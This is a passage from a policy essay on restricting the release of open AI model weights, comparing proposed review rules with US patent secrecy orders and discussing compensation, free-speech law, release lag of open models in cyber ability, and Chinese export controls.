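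The table treats all hazards of one type alike, but reviewers should be stricter about the worst of them. They should treat a concern about anything that could start a pandemic as confirmed until the second review is complete.

The confirmed column almost rules out open weights for a model that is good at hacking, for as long as the model adds serious risk. Some developers will object to this. The alternative is to publish a filtered version and hope that nobody spends $100 on retraining it, but someone probably will if many criminals want the missing ability.

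### Releasing the invented model

Suppose the second review confirms that the hypothetical model can break into small-company networks that existing open models can't. That puts it in the confirmed column for a general skill.

Removing the hazard isn't practical. The developer has already trained the model, so filtering the training data would mean retraining from scratch at nearly the full cost, and the new model might be worse at programming but still able to hack. Unlearning would cost less, but an attacker could undo it almost immediately.

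The developer should give defenders access first. These could include security companies, the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and organisations that help small businesses and hospitals, whose networks are most at risk. Anyone who finds a new flaw by using the model should report it privately to whoever can fix it.

Everyone else could then use the model through a monitored service with safeguards against hacking. The service wouldn't need unusually strict safeguards for biology, because people can already download models that are just as capable in that field. Refusing a biologist's questions would hinder legitimate users a good deal and barely inconvenience anyone else. Approved security researchers could apply for access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and safety researchers could study its internal workings in a sandbox.

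The developer could still publish what data it trained the model on, how it built the model, and the test results, leaving out working attacks. It could also publish the weights of a smaller model that reviewers had cleared, for people who need a model they can run themselves. It shouldn't let hundreds of verified researchers download the main model, because a single leak would give attackers everything the limit was supposed to keep from them.

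## Appeal, compensation and what developers give in return

If a reviewer stops a developer from publishing model weights, the developer may want to challenge the decision or seek compensation. American inventors under secrecy orders have a legal right to compensation, but few have collected any, and courts have hardly considered whether the orders violate free speech. Compensation is also harder to justify for AI, because a developer can profit from keeping its weights private while other people lose out.

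### Two routes to payment

Section 183 of the patent statute lets an inventor claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order caused, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The inventor can first apply to the agency that requested the order. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary of a 2010 appeals court ruling, the inventor can do this once the order is the only thing preventing a patent. The deadline is six years after the patent office grants the patent.

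The agency can settle the whole claim. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can pay at most 75% of what it considers fair under the U.S. Code, and the inventor can sue for the rest. For example, an agency that valued the damage at $400,000 (an invented figure) could pay no more than $300,000, and the inventor would have to sue even for the other $100,000 that the agency agreed was due. Maune (2012), in *Patent Secrecy Orders*, wants Congress to abolish the 75% limit. Doing so might also spare the government some lawsuits.

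The other route is to wait for the patent and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. In Constant v. United States (1980), Judge Davis read the statute as requiring only that the inventor had been under a secrecy order, had received the patent and had made no earlier claim to the agency. But the patent office can't grant the patent until the order ends, which may take decades.

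On either route, an inventor whose application doesn't qualify for a patent gets no compensation. That makes sense for lost patent rights but not for lost sales, because a secrecy order can stop people from selling products that would make money even without a patent.

### What an inventor has to prove

Maune recounts that Constant won the right to sue but lost the case. He had invented a system for identifying vehicles automatically and was under a secrecy order for fifteen months from May 1970. He argued that the order had put him behind his competitors at a critical time. The court found that no American market for such systems had developed, and that he hadn't built or tested his own before the order ended. It also refused to reimburse him for what he had spent getting the order lifted.

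The court relied on discussions at the congressional hearings before the law passed to require evidence of "actual damages", a phrase that doesn't appear in section 183. The public shouldn't have to pay for profits that an inventor only imagined, but an inventor under a secrecy order can't look for customers, who would be the best evidence of a market. Courts have since used the same standard to dismiss claims over sensors in aircraft wings and a stealthy thruster for ships.

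Maune distinguishes the cost of abandoning a business, which an inventor can often prove with receipts, from the loss of future sales, which may be impossible to prove. He proposes a compensation board that would set a reasonable royalty based on an invention's usefulness, novelty and importance, and would also consider development costs. The board would pay whether or not the government had used the invention. It would sometimes pay for inventions that nobody would have bought, but that seems fairer than making inventors prove how well their inventions would have sold when the order kept anyone from finding out.

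Inventors have a better chance of compensation when the government has used the invention, because a court can award a royalty on that use. Farrand Optical developed a bombsight for the Army Air Corps during the Second World War and came under a secrecy order in 1949. It spent five years negotiating and rejected an offer of $30,000 as "grossly inadequate". A court eventually ruled that it was entitled to royalties.

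Agencies can also wear inventors down by not answering. Linick, who had improved a type of guided munition, waited nearly three years for a substantive reply from the Army. When he sued, the government argued that he hadn't finished the agency's own procedure. The court let him continue, but in an earlier case the court ruled that an inventor who sued after nine months hadn't waited long enough. Maune suggests a two-year limit, after which any inventor could sue.

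### What inventors have received

In 1980 a House committee reported on how the government treated private inventors. According to Maune, the committee counted 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1979, of which nine led to payment. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". This was a slight exaggeration, since nearly a third of the claims led to some payment, but 29 claims in 34 years is very few. Some inventors may have thought they had little chance, and others may not have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile.

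The committee also objected that private inventors had to choose between publishing without a patent's protection and applying for a patent at the risk of "Government confiscation of their ideas", in the report's words as Nestor quotes them.

A federal appeals court made claims somewhat easier to bring in Halpern v. United States (1958), so inventors don't always have to wait for a secrecy order to end before going to court. Halpern had invented a way to hide objects from radar, and he sued for compensation while his order was still in force. The court allowed a closed trial, provided that it created no "serious risk of divulgence of military secrets".

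The best-documented recent payment was only $63,000. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in May 2014 and settled for that amount in December 2015, according to court papers on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The settlement isn't a reliable measure of what the order cost them, because people often accept less than they have lost to avoid a long case.

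### Why courts have hardly tested secrecy orders

The Damnjanovics also argued that the order violated their First Amendment right to free speech because it stopped them from describing their invention to potential customers. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it takes place. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified such a restraint.

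A secrecy order also forbids speech in advance, yet Nestor's search of legal databases found only two First Amendment challenges to such orders. In one of them, the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order. Other cases may be under seal.

One reason is that few people have reason to complain. Only about 15 private inventors a year receive an order. Most of the other orders go to government employees and contractors, who usually expect secrecy.

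Those few inventors have trouble establishing standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that a court could remedy. An inventor who sues before receiving an order can rarely prove that one is coming, because the criteria are secret. Farag, who had devised a cheap way to enrich uranium, asked the government to impose an order on his application and sued when it refused. Other inventors can hardly predict when they will receive an order if the government declined to impose one on a possible route to nuclear bombs.

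Suing after an order ends doesn't work either. The Damnjanovics lost the chance to challenge their order by obeying it until the Air Force lifted it. The Air Force then argued that the restriction on their speech was a past injury, and the court agreed. It dismissed their First Amendment claim but let part of the case continue.

While an order is in force, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes end a case whose subject is itself secret. A closed trial like Halpern's might get around this, but only if the inventor doesn't need the government to reveal new secrets. An agency that expects to lose can also lift the order, which ends the free-speech claim before a judge rules on it.

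Nestor recommends better procedures for hearing secret cases and a rule that would let inventors bring a First Amendment claim after an order has ended. The second change would be particularly useful because an agency could no longer avoid a ruling by lifting the order.

### Whether the orders are constitutional

Nestor compares secrecy orders with the Pentagon Papers. The government couldn't stop newspapers from printing documents that its own officials had written and classified, so she argues that it should find it even harder to justify an order that stops private inventors from disclosing their own ideas. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to meet the test, so the Invention Secrecy Act as a whole may be constitutional. But she thinks a particular inventor might have a strong case.

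She also cites the judge in Farag's case, who thought the danger from somebody reading his application "too remote and generalized". She thinks this calls all secrecy orders into question. That goes too far, because the judge decided only whether Farag had standing to demand secrecy, not whether the government could have imposed it.

The strongest reply to Nestor is that the Pentagon Papers were a history of government policy, while a patent application explains how to make something. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss a closer parallel, United States v. Progressive (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had worked out the design himself from unclassified sources. Information can therefore be dangerous enough to suppress even if it didn't come from the government. But a newspaper soon published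 similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

The Supreme Court has also accepted some limits on speech for national security. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), it upheld a law that stopped an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Because the case concerned a criminal law rather than an order against one publication, it supports secrecy orders only indirectly.

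This reply is convincing for a method of enriching uranium but not for an inflatable boat. It also justifies only the decision to keep an invention secret, not the procedure, in which officials decide even the appeals. That procedure is probably the part of the Act most vulnerable to a court challenge, and it would be a poor template for a rule on model weights.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

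If publishing weights isn't speech, the First Amendment doesn't prevent the government from restricting it. The closest precedents come from disputes over computer code, mostly about encryption.

| Case | What the person wanted to publish | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein v. Department of State (1999) | An encryption program by an academic cryptographer | Source code was speech when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas, so the government couldn't require this kind of licence |
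| Junger v. Daley (2000) | Encryption programs on a law professor's website | The First Amendment protects source code, but a court should also consider what the code does |
| Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) | A program for unlocking DVDs | Code is partly speech, but the government could ban this program because of what it did |

The Bernstein ruling covered source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It didn't extend to object code, which a computer produces from source code and people can hardly read. Mark and Scher also stress that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Supporters of open weights therefore can't rely on the popular idea that courts have declared all code to be speech.

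Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. Mark and Scher similarly compare weights to object code. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but the developer didn't produce the numbers to communicate with them.

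The opposing case starts from what models produce. An article in Lawfare argues that there is a strong case that language models are themselves "pure speech", because developers make them from human expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised regardless of where the information comes from. He also argues that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

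These arguments work better against censoring a model's answers than against withholding its weights. Someone who uses a model through an ordinary service can still receive information, and the developer can still express its editorial choices there. The arguments are more persuasive for people in excluded countries and for users who want to make their own choices by altering the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* denies that a chatbot's opinions are messages from one human to another, but accepts that some laws about weights might still be unconstitutional.

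Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. A law aimed at the content of speech must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, but courts apply an easier test to a law aimed at something else, such as what a program does. Mark and Scher expect that reviewing a model for instructions on biological weapons might count as restricting content.

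A limit based on a model's hacking ability would probably be easier to defend, because a reviewer can test whether the model breaks into a computer without judging anything it writes for people. The government's legal position may therefore be weakest for biology, where the worst accident or attack could be much larger. But preventing a pandemic is about as compelling an interest as a government could have.

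Mark and Scher think courts would protect research papers and training methods much more strongly than weights. To stop a researcher from publishing, the government might have to prove that the paper would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. This is a legal reason to prefer a rule that blocks the release of weights but lets developers explain their work. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow legal path to regulating even weights.

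### Licensing weights with free-speech safeguards

In October 2026 Vagle proposed that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although nobody yet knows whether weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would shield developers from arbitrary decisions whatever courts decide, and would give the licensing rule a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech.

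American courts have already defined such protections in cases about film censors and permits for public events. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The table compares secrecy orders with what a rule for weights would need.

| Safeguard | Patent secrecy order | A rule for weights |
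|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Harm to national security, which the Act doesn't define | A published description of the abilities that justify a limit |
| Deadline | None in the Act for the agency's decision | A fixed period, such as 30 days, with one short extension if a test flags the model |
| Reasons | The inventor may never learn them | Full reasons for the developer, and a public summary without dangerous details |
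| Burden of proof | The agency's opinion is enough | The government must show that release adds serious risk |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | To a judge within weeks, with closed hearings where necessary |
| Who can object | The applicant | The developer, and users or researchers with evidence of harm |

Court review is harder to arrange for weights than for most permits, because nobody can recall published weights if a higher court overturns a ruling that allowed their release. The weights should therefore stay private until the appeals end. The courts would have to work quickly, or a developer could win its case after the model has become obsolete. Congress could set a deadline of, say, 60 days for the first ruling, and give judges independent experts who can examine the test results.

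The reviewer might also need more time than its deadline allows. Letting it ask a judge for a short extension would be safer than letting it grant itself one.

The rule should also say when a developer acquires a right to publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of Mark and Scher's paper, argues that the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure requires the government to define when developers gain a legal interest in their models. Congress could say that the right begins when the reviewer clears a model or misses the deadline for a decision. Developers and investors would then know in advance that training a model doesn't guarantee permission to release it.

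The American review of closed models had few of these safeguards in the autumn of 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a nonprofit's lawsuit for information about it. A developer can't easily show that officials have misapplied an unpublished standard.

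Groups that disagree about much else want limits on this power. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the government should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts, and suggests letting Congress overrule the restriction.

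### Who bears the cost of withheld weights

A secrecy order usually hurts the inventor, but Gross writes that established firms and those that already rely on secrecy "may stand to benefit from compulsory secrecy" if it hurts their rivals or protects them from competing inventions. He found that wartime orders affected large firms less than small ones, which is consistent with this.

Such gains are much more likely when a developer withholds the weights, because it can still sell access to the model. It may earn more than it would by publishing them, since no other company can host the same model at a lower price. The losers are customers who pay more, researchers who can't examine the model, and companies that would have built on it. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits from open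 weights across industries, including lower AI costs.

In an invented example, a developer would earn $80 million a year from a model if it kept the weights private, but $50 million if it published them, because other companies would offer the model more cheaply. Publication would save customers $60 million.

| | Developer's income | Customers' savings |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | $50 million | $60 million |
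| Weights withheld | $80 million | None |
| Effect of withholding | Gains $30 million | Lose $60 million |

Compensation modelled on section 183 would pay nothing to the customers, who lost money, because the statute compensates only the inventor's side. A court that required actual damages would rightly award the developer nothing. A royalty based on the model's value, like the one Maune's board would award for inventions, would be worse, because the government would pay the developer on top of the $30 million it had already gained.

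Some developers would still be worse off. A university may be unable to run a public service, and a start-up may earn its living by adapting an open model for clients. These developers resemble the small wartime firms that secrecy orders hurt most. The government could pay their documented costs, but paying someone to host the model would often be better because it would give the developer an income and the public some access.

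Paying users individually would be unworkable, because nobody knows who would have downloaded the weights or what they would have made with them. A rule could give them something more useful than money by requiring a developer that keeps a profitable model private to provide free access for independently chosen researchers, discounts for small organisations and good documentation of how it made the model. This duty should apply only to developers that sell access, because imposing it on everybody would punish a university for building a model that turned out to be dangerous.

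Who loses from a limit also affects who will appeal it. A private inventor under a secrecy order has reason to object, but a developer that profits from a limit may be happy to leave it in place. If only the developer can appeal, some mistaken limits will last because nobody with the right to challenge them wants to. Users and researchers should therefore be able to ask for a new review. To keep the number of requests manageable, the reviewer could require evidence, for example that an equally capable open model already exists.

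Critics already suspect that commercial motives influence the debate. An article in the legal scholar Farahany's newsletter warns that some calls for regulation might protect profitable businesses more than the public. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to remove what makes open models good. A limit can be justified even if a company profits from it, so the company's motives don't settle the question, but they are a good reason for someone other than the company to run the tests.

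### The Manhattan Institute's trade

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a way to give users something back. The think tank's plan starts from the leading American AI laboratories' request that Congress exempt them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats. These include theft of their models and distillation, in which somebody trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

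Under the plan, laboratories that claimed this exemption would have to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them. It also says the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, in part because they fear distillation.

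Like the patent bargain, this trade offers a private benefit in return for publication.

| | Patent bargain | Manhattan Institute's trade |
|---|---|---|
| What the government offers | An exclusive right for a limited time | Permission for competitors to cooperate on security |
| What the public gets | A description of the invention | Weights that people can run and alter |
| When the public gets it | Usually eighteen months after the application | On a schedule, after a risk evaluation |
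| If publication is too dangerous | A secrecy order suspends both sides of the bargain | The laboratory doesn't publish that model |

The plan's main attraction is that it would benefit the people who lose out when weights are withheld. Start-ups could build on the released models, and several companies could host each one, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing. The laboratories would keep their newest models to themselves for a while, but many users could manage with a slightly older one, so the trade would satisfy much of the demand for openness at little added risk.

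The bottom row of the table shows a problem, though. An inventor under a secrecy order can't receive the patent until the order ends, and so has a reason to want the order lifted. A laboratory whose model failed the risk evaluation might keep its antitrust protection and its private weights, and would then have little reason to make the next model safe enough to publish. Suspending the protection after a failed test would restore the incentive, but it would also stop laboratories from cooperating on security just when one of them had built a dangerous model. It would be better to require the laboratory to publish a substitute, such as a smaller model or one trained without the hazardous knowledge.

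Deciding what counts as a capable model is also difficult. Without an equivalent of patent law's enablement requirement, a laboratory could meet its obligation by publishing models that nobody wants. Congress could require each release to score as well on a set of independent tests as the best open models already available, though laboratories might then train their models for the tests.

Companies that meet to discuss theft could also discuss prices or agree to delay their releases. A joint campaign against distillation might shut out small competitors as well as foreign copyists. The exemption should therefore cover a short list of subjects, and antitrust officials should be able to inspect records of the companies' discussions.

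A more basic objection is that cooperation against theft benefits the public even if the laboratories publish nothing. A company that strongly preferred to keep its weights private might turn down the trade, and the public would get neither better security nor open models. Congress could avoid this by allowing the most urgent cooperation, such as warnings about an attack in progress, without conditions. Laboratories would have to publish weights only if they wanted broader protection.

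A patent applicant has to describe the invention before receiving the exclusive right, whereas a laboratory could enjoy antitrust protection for months before its first release was due. If the laboratory then broke its promise to release, officials could withdraw the protection but couldn't undo the cooperation that had already taken place. Congress could grant the exemption for one year at a time and renew it only for laboratories that had made the previous year's releases.

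## How long to withhold and when to stop

Withholding a model's weights protects people only until somebody publishes an equally hazardous model. How long that takes depends partly on the release lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. For cyber ability, recent estimates of the lag are roughly four to seven months.

### How far behind open models are

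In July 2026, AISI measured how far the best open models lagged behind closed ones in cyber ability by finding the older closed models that matched them. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model published in June, did about as well as the leading closed models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. The lag was therefore four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attack, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

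AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The research organisation Epoch AI published a newer estimate in *Open-weight models* on 16 October. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in cyber ability and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

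| What the estimate measures | Who made it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be training their models for the public tests, deliberately or not. GLM-5.3 would seem to have closed the gap if judged only by CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, where it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

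The lag could also grow. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat them as quickly. If Epoch AI counted the lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the best open model had only reached the level of early 2026, before those jumps.

None of these cyber figures applies to biology, as AISI cautions. To know how long a limit on a biological capability would last, a reviewer has to measure the lag for biology separately.

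### What shortens the lag

Competent developers working on the same problem often reach the same result independently. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, gives this as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success, since the company and the university group it came from have worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone else. In another example, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

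A developer can also improve an existing model quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the two models share the same base, so all the gains came from further training. The new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting flaws, and Z.ai says this ability developed faster than it had expected. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a rival five months behind will stay that far behind.

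A developer can also catch up by training on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of doing this with an Anthropic model. That isn't proof, but The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation. NIST published the British and American finding that Kimi K3 was far behind the newest closed models at cyber tasks, although it is strong in other ways.

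One plausible reason is that closed services refuse many hacking requests, so developers who train models on their outputs collect few examples of good hacking. If so, a service's safeguards also make its hacking ability harder to copy. But these developers can still collect examples of general programming, which much of hacking ability depends on.

Someone who steals the weights has no lag. A government that stole a model would probably keep it private, so the limit would still protect people against ordinary criminals. If the thief posted the weights online, the limit would be pointless from that day.

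A government can enforce a limit only on developers within its reach. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so how long an American limit works depends largely on what Chinese developers publish.

Publishing a model's weights also shortens the lag for everybody else, because rivals can start from those weights instead of training their own from scratch.

### China's position

President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "We must … encourage open source and openness". His next point called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. For that reason, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with the many people who took the first remark as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance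 them.

China has good reasons to allow open releases, which bring its companies attention, investors and staff. American chip controls also make it hard for those companies to serve many users while training new models, but open weights let users run the models on their own computers.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release if it wanted to, so its officials evidently found the risks of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the government already watches online communication closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change them.

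Since that speech, developers and officials have begun to restrict releases, though only mildly. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. It then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

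Two weeks is long enough to test a model and warn the makers of the most important software, but hardly long enough for anyone to install many patches. According to Axios, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws by then, over 1,000 of them serious.

The Chinese government proposed its export controls on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 AI technologies and exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies had to start registering transfers immediately, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the full rules. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry's reasons include the danger of AI that writes malicious code to attack vital systems.

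The controls cover transfers of the technology itself, with simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The exemption for public technology doesn't apply to a new model that hasn't been published yet, so Beijing has gained the most control over first releases.

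So far Beijing has used that control lightly. Six days after the proposal, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times describes Beijing as leaving the supply of models open while making clear that it could cut off that supply.

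The clearest sign of restraint came from DeepSeek on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy under which the company compares each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and tests the model without its online service's safeguards.

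| DeepSeek's level | How capable the model is in a hazardous field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | The standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but weaker than leading closed ones | Further risk analysis and safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | The same approval, and a documented margin of safety below the company's limits |

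This is close to what a good reviewer would do. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. Liu also questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The first real evidence will come when the policy requires DeepSeek to withhold a model that would otherwise beat its competitors.

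### Whether one country's limit is useless

Opponents of American limits often argue that the limits would only hand the market to China. Hedlin makes a careful version of this argument. If the United States abandoned open weights, he writes, less safe Chinese models would spread further, and American closed models couldn't replace them because many users want models they can modify and run themselves.

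This argument is right about a model that is no more capable than its open competitors. If people can already download a Chinese model with the same hacking ability, withholding an American one protects almost nobody. The argument is much weaker for a model that leads, because withholding it keeps criminals from downloading that ability until a foreign developer catches up.

A country can therefore avoid most useless limits by restricting only models that are ahead of every open rival, foreign or domestic. If Chinese developers were always ahead, this rule would restrict no American models, and American developers would have to do little beyond testing. The rule would also not restrict the Chinese models, which only their developers or the Chinese government could withhold.

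One country's choices can also affect another's limits without any agreement between their governments. DeepSeek measures its models against the strongest open model in the world. If an American developer published a more capable one, some DeepSeek models would drop from L2 to L1, and the company could release them with less scrutiny. Until then, the stricter L2 conditions would continue to apply to those models.

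A formal agreement would still be better. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. Hedlin thinks they would find it easier to agree on standards for open models if both countries had advanced ones, because each would be giving up something comparable. An American proposal that restricted only Chinese companies would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

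Hedlin's concern about the market is also reasonable when considered over several years. A developer that repeatedly waits several months may lose customers for good, and the cost of a limit should include that loss.

### Five months of protection

Suppose the government withholds the hypothetical model for twelve months because the model can break into small companies' networks. The nearest open rival is five months behind and is released on schedule. For the first five months, the limit protects those companies, while researchers and customers do without the weights. For the remaining seven months, researchers and customers still do without them, but the limit protects almost nobody because criminals can download the rival.

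This can be written as a formula. Let *T* be the length of the limit and *L* the time until an equally hazardous open model appears. Let *v* be the value of the harm prevented in each month of protection, and *c* the monthly cost of withholding the weights. The net benefit is

*v* × min(*T*, *L*) − *c* × *T*,

where min(*T*, *L*) means whichever of the two is shorter. With invented values of $6 million a month for *v* and $2 million for *c*, the results are as follows.

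| Length of limit | Months of protection | Months of cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 5 | $20 million |
| 12 months | 5 | 12 | $6 million |
| 18 months | 5 | 18 | −$6 million |

If the benefits of protection outweigh its drawbacks, the best limit lasts exactly until the rival appears. If the drawbacks are greater, the developer should publish at once.

In practice, withholding a model probably deprives users of less over time as they move to newer ones, and the protection becomes less valuable as defenders make repairs. Nobody can measure either effect well, but the formula shows why a limit much longer than the release lag is hard to justify.

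It also assumes that a month without attacks is valuable in itself. A company that avoids a break-in for five months is better off, but if it does nothing with the time, criminals can attack it in the same way in the sixth. The delay is worth much more if defenders use it to make the attacks fail.

### What defenders would have to finish

AISI describes the release lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. For the hypothetical model, those defenders would need to make most small-company networks resistant to the attacks on the reviewer's list.

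| By the end of | What defenders should have finished |
|---|---|
| Month 1 | Run the model against the routers, remote-access software and servers that small companies use most, and report the flaws privately to their makers |
| Month 3 | Write and test repairs for the serious flaws, and send them out |
| Month 5 | Install the repairs on most networks, and replace or disconnect devices whose makers no longer support them |

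The last step is the hardest because the software makers can't do it alone. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A small company with no technical staff may be slower still. Automatic updates would help a great deal, and so would paying local firms to visit customers without them.

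A repair can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's published repairs into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Makers should therefore deliver a repair to users at the same time as they publish it. Quickly publishing many repairs that nobody installs could leave small companies in more danger than before.

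Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly defenders install protections. If they protected 10% of the remaining vulnerable networks each month, 59% would still be vulnerable after five months. At 30% a month, only 17% would be. The delay would prevent most of the attacks at the faster rate but mostly postpone them at the slower one.

The reviewer should set a target before the limit begins. For example, it could recruit a sample of small companies whose networks the model can break into, and aim for the model to fail against 80% of them by the end of the fifth month. The networks should resemble those of ordinary companies, since volunteers are probably more careful than average.

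Defenders can start this work before the hypothetical model is released, because approved security companies can already use some closed models that are better at hacking. A government that started the work when those closed models appeared would have several more months, and might not need to restrict the open model at all.

### Why officials keep limits too long

Any one of the four agencies could impose a wartime order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which made orders hard to lift. Suppose, hypothetically, that each agency independently had a 10% chance of wanting a particular invention kept secret. The chance that at least one would want it kept secret was then 34%. If the danger later passed and each agency had an 80% chance of noticing and agreeing to lift the order, the chance that all four would agree was only 41%. Any rule that requires unanimity to end a restriction will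 have the same bias toward keeping it.

Officials also had little reason to hurry. Whoever approved a release could be blamed if the enemy used the invention, while keeping a harmless invention secret for an extra year would hurt the inventor but few other people would ever know. Even diligent, well-meaning officials would therefore tend to favor secrecy.

In the mass rescission of November 1945, orders instead lapsed unless an agency listed them as exceptions. So many ended mainly because the war was over, but the change of default surely helped.

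### How rarely peacetime orders end

Congress similarly made peacetime orders expire after a year unless renewed, but this has had little visible effect. In fiscal years 2015 to 2017, the government lifted 84 orders, an average of 28 a year, or 0.5% of the roughly 5,700 in force.

The rate at which orders end has since fallen. According to the patent office, orders in force rose from 5,878 at the end of fiscal 2019 to 6,471 five years later, an increase of 593. The office imposed 674 new orders in that time, so only about 81 can have ended, or about 16 a year, which is less than 0.3%. If that rate never changed, it would take more than two centuries for half of today's orders to end.

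The 4.1-year average in de Rassenfosse and colleagues' study of patents from 1982 to 2000 doesn't contradict this, because it counts only orders the government had lifted. Suppose the government imposes 100 orders, lifts ten after four years, and still has the other 90 in force thirty years later. The average for the lifted orders is four years, although a typical order has lasted more than thirty.

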